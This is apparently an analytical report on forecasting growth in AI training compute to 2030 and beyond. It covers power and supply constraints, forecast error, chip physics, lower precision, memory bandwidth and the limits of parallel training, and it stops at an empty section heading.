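The 4 stands for more efficient chips. Peak operations per watt grew by a factor of 1.28 a year between 2010 and 2024, which would give a factor of 4.4 over six years. The 2 stands for the change from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's peak speed. The 3 stands for longer runs. Among notable models, run length had grown by 20% a year since 2010, and six more years at that rate would turn Llama's 72 days into about seven months. A longer run uses the same amount of energy over more time, so fewer chips have to run at once.

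Each of these divisors could turn out differently, so the table below changes one at a time and keeps Epoch AI's values for the other two. The chip efficiency cases use the interval that Pilz and colleagues found for leading AI supercomputers, 1.25 to 1.43 times a year. The 4-bit case assumes that halving the number of bits again doubles the speed again.

| Improvement | Epoch AI's divisor | Less favourable case | More favourable case | Can it recur? |
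|---|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient chips | 4 | 3.8: 5.9 GW | 8.6: 2.6 GW | Yes, with new generations of chips |
| Lower precision | 2 | 1 (still 16-bit): 11 GW | 4 (4-bit): 2.8 GW | Once for each halving, and few halvings remain |
| Longer runs | 3 | 1 (still 72 days): 17 GW | 3.8 (nine months): 4.4 GW | No, once runs reach their longest useful length |

The run needs about 35 gigawatts if run length, numerical precision and chip efficiency all turn out badly, and about 1 gigawatt if all three turn out well. Run length and precision affect the power requirement most, and a developer can choose both, whereas more efficient chips have to come from manufacturers.

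Only the gain from chip efficiency can continue at a steady rate. The other two supply a factor of 6 out of the total of 24, and they help the forecast most if it stops in 2030. Between 2024 and 2030, the calculation has power demand growing by 2.4 times a year. Suppose that compute then continues to grow by 4.1 times a year, with 8-bit arithmetic already in use and runs at their full length. Power would have to grow by

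4.1 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 3.2 times a year

and two more years would take the run from under 6 gigawatts to nearly 60. In 2024 all the data centres in the United States had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts. A forecaster who carried the old ratio of power to compute past 2030 would miss this acceleration.

### Starting from plans

A supply model begins with what companies have ordered, announced or started to build. It is the most concrete of the four methods for the next few years, because a factory that will deliver chips in two years is usually already under construction. It includes new workarounds only after someone has committed money to them.

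However, companies' plans seldom reach as far ahead as the forecast. Epoch AI based its chip ceiling on the expansion plans of TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, but TSMC had announced how fast it would expand advanced packaging only up to 2026. For the years to 2030, Epoch AI assumed that GPU production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, in line with the recent expansion of packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Once the plans end, a supply model also extrapolates a past trend, in production rather than in training runs. Plans can also change quickly. Epoch AI cites the American utility Georgia Power, which raised its estimate of new electricity demand 17-fold within 18 months because of data centres and factories.

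Large projects also take longer to complete than small ones. The central guess in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, the time from the decision to build capacity to its first use. When the analysis appeared, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and this stock was multiplying by about 2.2 each year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. That 67-fold increase adds about 1.8 years to the lead time of a single project, but delays accumulate from one expansion to the next, so the adjusted forecast puts the cluster at around 2035. Spreading the increase over ten years instead of five lowers average growth to about 1.5 times a year. The five-year delay depends on the guess that each tenfold increase adds a year.

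This forecast is about a company's whole stock of compute. Its largest training run can grow faster than that if the run takes a rising share of the stock. According to *AI in 2030*, installed computing capacity grows by 2.3 times a year, and a frontier run uses about 2.5% of it while it lasts. (A newer figure for the growth of capacity, published in November 2026 and listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, is 2.6 times in a year.) If training compute grows by 4.5 times a year and runs keep getting longer by 1.4 times, the share that one run takes has to grow by

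4.5 ÷ (2.3 × 1.4) ≈ 1.4 times a year

At that rate, the share would take about seven years to rise from 2.5% to 26%, the most that Epoch AI's central estimate of 2024 allowed a single run. If runs stop getting longer, the share has to double almost every year, and it reaches 26% in three and a half years. A rising share is therefore another source of growth that must eventually run out, and a trend line for total compute would not show this.

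### How far off a trend can be

Forecasters who extend a trend often report only the uncertainty in its slope. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the full error should be and checked the answer against historical costs. They treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. In this model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

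*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (negative if the technology is getting cheaper) and *n* is the shock, whose standard deviation is *K*. In a random walk, the cost continues from wherever the shock left it, so shocks accumulate. With an ordinary fitted line, the forecaster instead expects the cost to return to the line after a bad year.

Suppose that a forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and predicts τ years ahead. The average squared error, measured in units of *K*², is then

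(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The term τ comes from future shocks. The term τ²/*m* comes from estimating the drift with limited data, and it grows faster because an error in the drift repeats every year. The fraction in front accounts for the forecaster also having to estimate *K*.

In Farmer and Lafond's data, for example, transistors have a *K* of 0.24 and a drift of −0.50, which means that their price fell by about 40% a year. With ten past changes and a five-year horizon, the formula gives 9/7 × (5 + 2.5) ≈ 9.6. The square root is 3.1, and multiplying by 0.24 gives a typical error of 0.74 in the logarithm, or a factor of about 2.1 in the price. The last column of the table includes Farmer and Lafond's correction for good and bad years that come in runs.

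| Years ahead | Predicted fall in price | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, shocks in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | factor of 1.3 | factor of 1.3 |
| 5 | 12-fold | factor of 2.1 | factor of 2.6 |
| 10 | 148-fold | factor of 3.4 | factor of 5.0 |

The errors grow, but much more slowly than the predicted change, so a ten-year forecast of transistor prices would still have been useful.

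To test the model, Farmer and Lafond used data on 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and industrial chemicals. They made 6,391 forecasts, starting from each possible past date, using only the five most recent yearly changes and predicting up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate in the formula. The squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, which is why the correction is necessary. Beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress tended to be slower than predicted, but few data series were long enough to test this.

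The tests covered costs, so they don't give a value of *K* for training compute, but values borrowed from other technologies give an idea of the likely error. A four-year forecast based on the eight years of growth since 2018, at 4.2 times a year, predicts about 310-fold growth. The typical error would be a factor of 2 if training compute were as steady as transistor prices, and a factor of 11 if it were as erratic as the cost of DNA sequencing (*K* = 0.83). The higher value deserves some weight, because Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were also more volatile, and training compute has grown faster than any of their 53 technologies improved. Future shocks account for two-thirds of the squared error in this example, but Epoch AI's interval of 3.6 to 4.9 times a year covers only uncertainty in the trend's slope.

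Agreement between methods reduces this uncertainty only partly, because different methods can make the same errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts that extend a cost trend over time with forecasts from Wright's law, which ties falling cost to the total amount produced so far. In the great majority of cases, the two methods were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Something similar may apply to Epoch AI's 2024 report, where the trend line and the combined ceilings both came to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The ceilings also depend on extrapolated trends, in chip efficiency, packaging and data-centre capacity. If investment in AI fell sharply, both figures would probably be too high.

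### Do past workarounds justify the trend?

The argument for trusting the total over its parts is that engineers replace one technique with another. Each technique improves for a while and then stalls, but buyers want computation and will take it from whatever source is cheapest, so the total can improve steadily even if none of its parts does. Farmer and Lafond's results give this view some support. Their data include several sharp breaks in trend, and their forecasts used no knowledge of how the technologies were engineered, yet the errors stayed close to the size their model predicted. Expert judgement has not always done better. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

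The objection is that people remember the limits that engineers overcame, while technologies that stopped at their first barrier rarely appear in collections of trends. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists historical parallels of both kinds for the future of AI capabilities. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 because new methods replaced old ones, and Moore's law held for five decades. But passenger aircraft, which got rapidly faster from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots, and the discovery of antibiotics slowed after the 1960s as researchers exhausted what the existing methods could find. A forecaster in 1960 could have drawn an impressive trend line for aircraft speed. Faster aircraft were possible, but for passenger flights the practical drawbacks outweighed the gain.

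Farmer and Lafond's sample is open to this objection. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the full period, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster midway through the period would not have known which ones to drop. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis on random halves of the remaining technologies, but this check cannot reveal a bias from dropping the failures, since none of the halves included them. The 13 are also a poor measure of how often progress stops, because some of them, such as crude oil, petrol, maize and sugar, are commodities whose prices had shown no clear fall rather than technologies that ran into a barrier.

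Extending the trend past a known hardware limit is less risky over short periods. *AI in 2030* looks about five years ahead, and over that period the trend can fail only if a limit takes effect soon and no workaround is ready. Bengio and colleagues judge it technically feasible for training compute to keep growing at its current rate until around 2030, without a fundamental bottleneck in chip manufacturing or energy. Beyond that date, forecasters rely more heavily on workarounds that do not yet exist, and a list of past successes cannot show how often such workarounds arrive. Estimating that frequency would require a list of limits that engineers named in advance, including those that were never overcome.

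## What happened when chips ran into physical limits?

A processor works in steps set by a clock, and for decades chips got faster largely because their clocks did. That ended in the mid-2000s, when faster clocks began to produce more heat than chips could get rid of. Since then, designers have improved chips by fitting more arithmetic into each step, but several of their methods work only once.

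### Why clock speeds stopped rising

In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how a chip changes when its transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits, get smaller. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to

*C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it takes up per volt), *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the clock speed. Suppose that engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4 and lower the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance falls 1.4-fold and *V*² falls by half, while the smaller transistor can switch 1.4 times faster. Its power therefore halves, and so does its area. A square millimetre of chip now holds twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times faster, and gives off no more heat than before. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

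Dennard scaling depended on lowering the voltage. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2006), lowering it from 5 volts to 1 had by itself cut power 25-fold. But a transistor that switches on at a lower voltage also leaks more current when it is off. The insulating layer inside the transistor could not get much thinner either. By 2003 it was about 1.2 nanometres thick, or three to four molecular layers, and manufacturers stopped thinning it.

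If the voltage stays the same, the lower capacitance only offsets the faster clock, so each transistor uses as much power as before. Each square millimetre holds twice as many transistors and so gives off twice the heat. Even if the clock speed doesn't change, the heat per square millimetre rises 1.4-fold with each such shrink.

The industry's forecasts missed this. Chip makers jointly published a roadmap of the properties future chips would need. Design & Reuse, a trade website, reported the clock speeds in the 1999 edition, and Kahng (2002) reproduced those in the 2001 edition.

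| Year | 1999 roadmap (GHz) | 2001 roadmap (GHz) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 2003 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 2005 | 4.15 | 5.2 |
| 2006 | – | 5.6 |
| 2007 | – | 6.7 |

By September 2006, no processor had exceeded 4 GHz, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The 2001 roadmap's projection for that year was therefore at least 40% too high. The roadmap had also raised its projection for 2005 by a quarter, only a few years before clock speeds stalled. However, its figures were targets, and some depended on solutions that nobody had yet found. The 2007 edition cut the projections sharply.

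Voltage has fallen even more slowly than people expected after the stall. MIT Lincoln Laboratory cited a projection that voltage would drop from 1 volt to 0.5 over the next 15 years. Seventeen years later, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) put it at roughly 0.7. (CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors.) The paper gives the clock speed of Nvidia's H100 as 1.83 GHz, barely above the roadmap's figure for 2001.

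### More arithmetic in each step

Transistors kept shrinking after clock speeds stopped rising, and designers used the extra transistors to build more processing units that work in parallel. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023. Their clock speeds showed no significant change, while transistor counts doubled every 2.9 years and core counts every 3.4 years. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 1.83 billion clock cycles per second, or about 540,000 operations per cycle.

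This workaround only helps with work that splits into independent pieces, so programs whose steps must happen in order did gain speed more slowly. Matrix multiplication splits very well, because a chip can calculate each number in the result without waiting for the others. A forecaster in 2001 who extended the trend in operations per second would therefore have predicted the computing power available for AI much better than one who extended the trend in clock speeds.

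Matrix units came next. In an ordinary processor, fetching an instruction, decoding it and collecting its data use most of the energy, and the arithmetic uses very little. In an extreme example from *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), adding two 16-bit integers takes 0.032 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), but a complex general-purpose processor uses about 250 picojoules for the whole instruction. A matrix unit multiplies two small grids of numbers with one instruction, which spreads the overhead over many operations. Dally, who is Nvidia's chief scientist, gives an overhead of about 30 picojoules per instruction for the company's chips, based on an older manufacturing process.

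| Instruction | Energy for the arithmetic (picojoules) | Share of total energy lost to overhead |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiplication and addition | 1.5 | 95% |
| Four multiplications, added together | 6 | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix instruction | 110 | 21% |
| 8-bit matrix instruction | 160 | 16% |

Going from the first row to the third cuts the energy per multiplication about 16-fold, but leaves little more to gain from this method. Removing all the remaining overhead would cut the energy use of a 16-bit matrix instruction by only 21%.

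Designers also used numbers with fewer bits. A multiplication circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the bits in both cuts the circuit to about a quarter of its size. Dally lists the energy for a 32-bit integer multiplication as 3.1 picojoules, and for an 8-bit one as 0.2. As a rough rule, though, halving the precision only doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. One likely reason is that the chip must also move and store the numbers, and halving the bits only halves that work.

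On the H100, the effects of matrix units and shorter numbers can be roughly separated. Epoch AI found that the chip's matrix units are about 7 times as fast as its plain 32-bit arithmetic when they use a shortened 19-bit format, 15 times as fast with 16-bit numbers and 30 times as fast with 8-bit numbers. The matrix units thus account for most of the first factor of 7, and shorter numbers account for the two doublings that follow. Across all accelerators, the average gains were smaller, at 5, 8 and 13 times for the same three number lengths and 18 times for 4-bit integers.

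### Keeping the chip supplied with data

Memory has improved much more slowly than processors. Sarah Constantin's essay *The Transistor Cliff* (*Asterisk*, 2023) reports that over about 20 years, the bandwidth of ordinary memory chips (the amount of data they can deliver each second) grew 30-fold while processor speed grew 90,000-fold. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. Fetching data from a separate memory chip also takes a lot of energy. In Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number that way takes 640 picojoules, about 170 times as much as multiplying it, while reading it from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit takes 5 picojoules.

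High-bandwidth memory is the main hardware workaround. Its stacked chips have many more connections to the processor than ordinary memory does, so more bits can cross at once without a faster clock. Heat limits how high the chips can be stacked. Asterisk put the memory's price at $120 per gigabyte, against about $3 for ordinary memory. By late 2025, its supply was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production.

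The other workaround is to use each number many times once the chip has read it. In the time an H100 takes to read one byte, it can do about 300 operations on 16-bit numbers, or 600 for each 16-bit number it reads. Multiplying two grids of *n* by *n* numbers takes about 2*n*³ operations on 2*n*² numbers, or *n* operations per number. Grids at least 600 wide can therefore keep the chip busy if it stores the numbers nearby while it works on them. Large language models use grids thousands of numbers wide.

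A forecast that overlooks these workarounds can be badly wrong. An essay in Asterisk considered a scenario in which memory bandwidth is the limiting factor and developers accept at most a doubling of the time spent moving data. In that scenario, training compute could grow by at most 3 times by 2030 and 17 times by 2040. Epoch AI's estimates of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 imply 25-fold growth by July 2025. The GPT-4 estimate is very uncertain, but growth has almost certainly passed the limit for 2030. The essay listed better memory and more efficient software as possible ways out, but its calculation tied the whole training run to the bandwidth of a single chip, even though each added chip brings its own memory.

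### Two dies in one chip

A lithography machine prints circuits by projecting light through a mask onto silicon, and it can cover only a limited area at a time. Epoch AI puts that area at 858 square millimetres for the most advanced machines. The H100's die, the single piece of silicon that carries its circuits, measures 814 square millimetres, so Nvidia could not have made it much larger.

Nvidia built its B200, released in 2024, by joining two dies of the maximum size. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) gives the speed of the link between them as 10 terabytes per second. That is faster than the chip's memory, which delivers 8 terabytes per second, and more than five times as fast as its connection to other chips. Software can therefore treat the two dies as one processor.

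Dally doesn't say in his slides whether the B200's speeds assume sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip half of a model's weights if they are zero. But his breakdown of the gains behind the B200's top speed includes sparsity, so the table compares the B200 with the H100's sparse rating.

| | H100 | B200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 8-bit operations per second | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 10 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 |
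| Operations per second in the fastest format | 4 × 10¹⁵ (8-bit) | 20 × 10¹⁵ (4-bit) | 5 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.3 | 8 | 2.4 |

A fivefold gain in top speed is only 2.5-fold at equal precision, and 1.25-fold per die at that precision. Memory bandwidth kept pace with computing speed in this generation, because it grew almost as much as 8-bit speed and each byte holds twice as many values when they are 4-bit.

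Designers can repeat this workaround by adding a third or fourth die. But each die needs its own silicon and electricity, and joining dies does little to make an operation cheaper or more efficient. In the hardware formula for training compute, joining dies mostly moves growth from the number of chips to the speed of each chip. A forecaster who extends both trends without noticing this shift may count the same silicon twice.

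### Nvidia's account of its thousandfold gain

Dally compares the K20X, a chip from 2012 that did 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which does 4,000 trillion. That is a 1,015-fold gain in about a decade. He attributes it to four causes:

16 (number formats) × 12.5 (more complex instructions) × 2.5 (manufacturing process) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

The factors multiply to the right total. In his 2024 update, which covers 12 years and includes the B200, the factors are 32, 12.5, 3 and 2, with another 2 for the second die. Their product is 4,800, close to the stated gain of 5,000-fold.

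These figures come from the company that sells the chips, and the comparison is as favourable as it could be. It compares 32-bit arithmetic in 2012 to 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity, and it concerns inference. A developer who trains a model with 16-bit numbers and no sparsity, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B, gets 989 trillion operations per second from an H100. That is 250 times as many as the K20X, or growth of about 1.7 times a year.

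The split between causes also depends partly on how it is calculated. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, presents the small factor for manufacturing as a sign that chip design has taken over from shrinking transistors. A calculation from rated speeds divides the same total differently. An H100's 8-bit speed without sparsity is 30 times its plain 32-bit speed. The 32-bit speed must therefore be about 67 trillion operations per second, which is 17 times the K20X's.

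| Dally's breakdown | Factor | Breakdown by rated speed | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | Plain 32-bit arithmetic | 17 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | Matrix units | 7.4 |
| Number formats | 16 | Shorter numbers | 4 |
| Sparsity | 2 | Sparsity | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | Product | about 1,000 |

The factor of 17 includes everything that made ordinary arithmetic faster, such as many more transistors and more power. Dally's factor of 2.5 must measure something narrower, perhaps the improvement in the individual transistor. If so, his other headings include the extra arithmetic circuits that smaller transistors made room for. His slides therefore don't show that chips could have improved 400-fold without smaller transistors.

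Chips also got faster by drawing more power. Dally puts the 12-year gain in efficiency at 1,250-fold, a quarter of the gain in speed, which implies that the B200 draws about four times as much power as the K20X.

### The trends that forecasters extend

Epoch AI's 2023 study fitted trends at a fixed precision of 32 bits, which excludes gains from shorter numbers and from matrix units.

| Accelerators, 2010–2023 | Doubling time | Growth a year |
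|---|---|---|
| Operations per second (32-bit) | 2.3 years | 1.35 |
| Operations per dollar (32-bit) | 2.1 years | 1.39 |
| Operations per joule (32-bit) | 3.0 years | 1.26 |
| Memory capacity | 4 years | 1.19 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 years | 1.19 |

The 17-fold gain in plain arithmetic between the K20X and the H100 works out to 1.33 times a year, almost exactly this trend. With new formats and matrix units included, performance per chip has grown by about 1.6 times a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated in November 2026. Over five years, growth of 1.6 times a year gives a 10-fold gain, while 1.35 times a year gives a 4.5-fold gain. Using the higher rate for a forecast means assuming that designers will find replacements for methods that are nearly used up.

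Performance per dollar has recently grown faster than the older trend. Epoch AI calculated it for all the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and found that it grew by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The calculation multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so doubling a chip's speed by halving its precision didn't count as an improvement.

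But growth was very uneven. It was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then close to 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. By the last quarter of 2025, Blackwell chips accounted for nearly 80% of the spending that Epoch AI tracked. A three-year series with one jump is a weak basis for a long forecast. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year, close to the trend in the 2023 study. Part of the growth may also come from a change in the mix of sellers, because Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at production cost and Nvidia's at the sale price.

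Epoch AI's overview gives two inconsistent rates of improvement in energy efficiency, 40% a year and a doubling every 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. The lower rate fits the overview's own example better. The B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as Nvidia's A100 did four years earlier, an improvement of 32% a year. The lower rate also agrees better with the 2023 study and with the factor of 1.28 that Epoch AI used in its forecast for 2030.

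### How many more times can precision halve?

Chips that use 8-bit numbers can halve their precision at most three more times, to 4 bits, 2 bits and 1 bit. If each halving doubled a chip's speed, all three would make it 8 times faster, equal to about seven years of growth at the fixed-precision rate. The move to 4 bits alone would equal a little over two years of that growth.

Training tolerates low precision less well than inference does. Each update changes the weights by a tiny amount, and a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so most updates would be lost to rounding. Meta added up its corrections in 32-bit precision for a similar reason.

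Engineers can make 4-bit numbers more accurate by carefully choosing which 16 values they represent. Dally shows that rounding to evenly spaced integers can cause errors of up to 33%, while spacing the values in proportion to their size reduces the largest error to 9%. Another technique gives each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale, so that one unusually large number does not force all the others to round to zero. Nvidia's researchers tested this on a small experimental chip, which ran a language model with 4-bit numbers and negligible loss of accuracy. The model had already been trained, so the test does not show that a model can be trained with 4-bit numbers.

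If developers keep sensitive calculations at higher precision, they get less than the full doubling in speed. For example, if they move 80% of the work to 4 bits and that part runs twice as fast, the run takes 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.6 of the original time, so it is about 1.7 times as fast.

Opinion on 4-bit training has shifted. Ho and colleagues noted several research proposals for it in 2023. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for 2030 assumed that it would not be useful. Epoch AI's 2026 overview lists 8 and 4 bits as today's common formats for AI, with "little or no room to shrink further". But that statement covers inference as well as training, and developers rarely disclose what precision they use in their largest runs. A forecast can reasonably include one more doubling from lower precision. Two doublings would require training with 2-bit numbers, which have only four possible values.

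### The energy limit of present transistors

If faster clocks, matrix units and shorter numbers have mostly run their course, the long-term question is how much energy an operation must use. Ho and colleagues estimated the limit for CMOS chips by adding up two costs, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (*Q* × *N*) + (*C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²)

Here *Q* is the energy lost when one transistor switches and *N* is the number of transistors that switch in one operation. In the second part, *C* is the capacitance per metre of wire, *L* is the average wire length and *V* is the voltage. The formula assumes one wire per switching transistor. Current leaking through idle transistors was too small to matter.

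Each input has a wide range. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and reliable switching probably takes 10 to 100 times as much. The best imaginable chip might switch 30 transistors for a 4-bit operation, while a less streamlined one might switch 3,000. Voltage could fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. The researchers drew values at random from these ranges and got a central result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with an uncertainty of about a factor of 5 either way at one standard deviation.

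An H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the limit for 4-bit operations, Ho and colleagues assumed that the minimum energy per operation is proportional to the square of the number of bits, which makes it 16 times higher for a 16-bit operation than for a 4-bit one. The 16-bit limit is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. Allowing for uncertainty, the remaining improvement is roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

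If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 to 3 years, the measured pace, a 40-fold gain would take until the late 2030s and a 207-fold gain until the mid-2040s. On this estimate, forecasts to 2030 do not reach the limit.

Progress could slow long before then, though. Ho and colleagues cite the industry's 2022 roadmap, which expects transistor spacing to shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037 and voltage to fall only to 0.6 volts. If wires get shorter in proportion, the energy to charge each one falls by

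(48 ÷ 38) × (0.7 ÷ 0.6)² ≈ 1.7

whereas the trend in efficiency would require a gain of at least 30-fold between 2022 and 2037. The remaining factor of almost 20 would have to come from better design. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 has about ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplication circuit would need, so eliminating all of that overhead would supply only about half of it. This is a rough comparison, and it relies on a successor to the roadmap that was badly wrong about clock speeds. That roadmap was too optimistic, however, and the new one would have to be too pessimistic for the trend to continue through smaller transistors alone.

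The limit applies only to chips that work as today's do, not to optical or analogue computing, circuits that recover energy instead of losing it as heat, or designs that compute inside the memory. In *AI+HW 2035*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) argue for several of these approaches because moving data now takes more energy than computing with it. They aim to make AI training and inference 1,000 times more efficient within ten years, which means doubling efficiency every year, nearly three times as often as chips have managed. Part of that gain would have to come from better models and software, and most of the hardware they propose is not yet in the accelerators used for large training runs.

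## How many chips can work on one training run?

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, the image-recognition model that began the current wave of AI, on two graphics cards. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole model, so they put half of each layer on each card and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. Engineers still get around the limits of a single chip by splitting the work, and Meta has run training on 98,000 chips at once. But every added chip adds traffic between chips and another part that can break, and some steps of training must happen in order.

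### Four ways to divide the work

Developers can split a training run across chips by dividing the batch, the weights within a layer, the stack of layers and, in mixture-of-experts models, the experts. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, worked out how much data traffic each method creates.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Each group computes a gradient, a set of corrections to the model's weights. The chips must add up these gradients before they can update the model.

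They do this with an all-reduce, an operation that adds up numbers held on different chips and gives every chip the total. Suppose that four chips each hold one number and that each message carries one partial sum. It takes at least three messages before any chip can have the total, because three of the numbers have to leave the chip they started on. The other three chips then need at least one more message each. That makes six messages, or 1.5 per chip. With *n* chips, the average number of messages each chip receives is

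2(*n* − 1) ÷ *n* ≈ 2

When a group of chips adds up its gradients, each chip receives about two numbers for every number in the total, however large the group is. Network switches that do some of the adding can roughly halve this. A gradient has one number per parameter, so each copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would receive about 810 billion numbers per batch. This amount doesn't depend on batch size, so a larger batch spreads the same traffic over more arithmetic.

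Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices across chips, as AlexNet's creators did. Each chip then has only part of a result, so the chips must combine their parts through all-reduces in every layer. Developers often keep this heavy traffic within one server, where the links are fastest.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a few consecutive layers. It needs little communication but can leave chips idle, because the last stage has nothing to do until the first results have passed through all the others. Developers shorten the wait by cutting the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the stages. With *p* stages and *m* microbatches, the idle share of the time is

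(*p* − 1) ÷ (*p* − 1 + *m*)

A pipeline with ten stages and ten microbatches leaves its chips idle 47% of the time, and using 90 microbatches reduces this to 9%. A newer schedule removes almost all the idle time by postponing part of the backward pass, but it needs about twice as many microbatches as stages.

Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips and sends each token to the chip that holds the expert assigned to it. This requires little communication between chips, and that communication can coincide with the transfers between pipeline stages.

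The table gives the total traffic, in numbers sent, for one update of the weights. *P* is the number of parameters, *b* the number of tokens in the batch, *L* the number of layers, *d* and *f* the two dimensions of a weight matrix, and *n* the number of parts.

| Form of parallelism | Total traffic per update | Growth with the number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2*P*(*n* − 1) | Proportional |
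| Tensor | about 8*bL*√(*dfn*) | Square root |
| Pipeline | 2*bd*(*n* − 1) | Proportional |
| Expert | 2*bd*(*L* − 1)(*n* − 1)/*n* | Levels off |

Developers combine these methods because relying on any one of them becomes inefficient. For a model without experts, if traffic were the only concern, the best way to use 16 times as many chips would be to split the matrices into four times as many parts, and the batch and the layers into twice as many parts each.

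Even with the best combination, adding chips to a training run eventually makes them spend more time waiting for data than calculating. A chip's share of a matrix multiplication is like a block with two dimensions from the weight matrix and one from the number of tokens. The amount of arithmetic is proportional to the block's volume, and the amount of data to move is proportional to its surface area. If eight times as many chips share the same multiplication, each dimension of the block is halved. Each chip then does an eighth of the arithmetic but still moves a quarter of the data, so it moves twice as much data per operation.

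### When data movement slows the run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that point by simplifying a language model to a stack of blocks with two weight matrices each, leaving out smaller operations such as attention. They assumed that training lasts three months and uses 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that DeepMind researchers recommended in the 2022 "Chinchilla" study. In their model, the chips sit in servers of eight, connected by NVLink within each server and by InfiniBand, a slower network, between servers. The batch size is about 4 million tokens for a run the size of GPT-3 and grows with the sixth root of training compute.

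For a server to stay busy, its arithmetic must take at least as long as its communication. Suppose that a server holds a square block of each weight matrix, *w* numbers wide, and processes *t* tokens at a time. Two matrices, each used once in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, need 6*w*²*t* multiplications. Four all-reduces bring in about 8*wt* numbers. The times are equal when

6*w*²*t* ÷ *C* = 8*wt* ÷ *B*, so *w* = 4*C* ÷ 3*B*

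where *C* is the number of multiplications the server does per second and *B* is the quantity of numbers it can receive per second. A server with eight H100s does 3.96 × 10¹⁵ multiplications and receives 2 × 10¹¹ numbers, so its block must be at least 26,400 numbers wide. This minimum restricts how many servers can share a layer efficiently.

The full simulation tries every way to divide the work and picks the fastest. It also accounts for memory speed and delays. The table shows the largest three-month run that still achieves at least 80% of a single chip's utilization.

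| Chip | Dense models (FLOP) | Mixture-of-experts models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |

The H100 has a lower threshold than the older A100 because an H100 server does arithmetic about 3.2 times as fast but receives data only twice as fast. A faster chip can therefore lower the threshold if its links do not speed up as much as its arithmetic.

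A dense run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months would need about 2.6 million H100s at their peak 16-bit speed, or 6.4 million at 40% utilization. It would use 40 times as much compute as Grok 4's training. If training compute kept growing 4.2 times a year from Grok 4's level, runs would reach that size in early 2028.

Developers could use more chips than the threshold, but each unit of computation would cost more. Beyond the threshold, utilization falls roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips would do about five times as much computation. The threshold itself is very uncertain. In the simplified formula behind it, the threshold depends on the fourth power of the link speed *w*, so a twofold error in link speed changes the threshold 16-fold.

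### The latency wall

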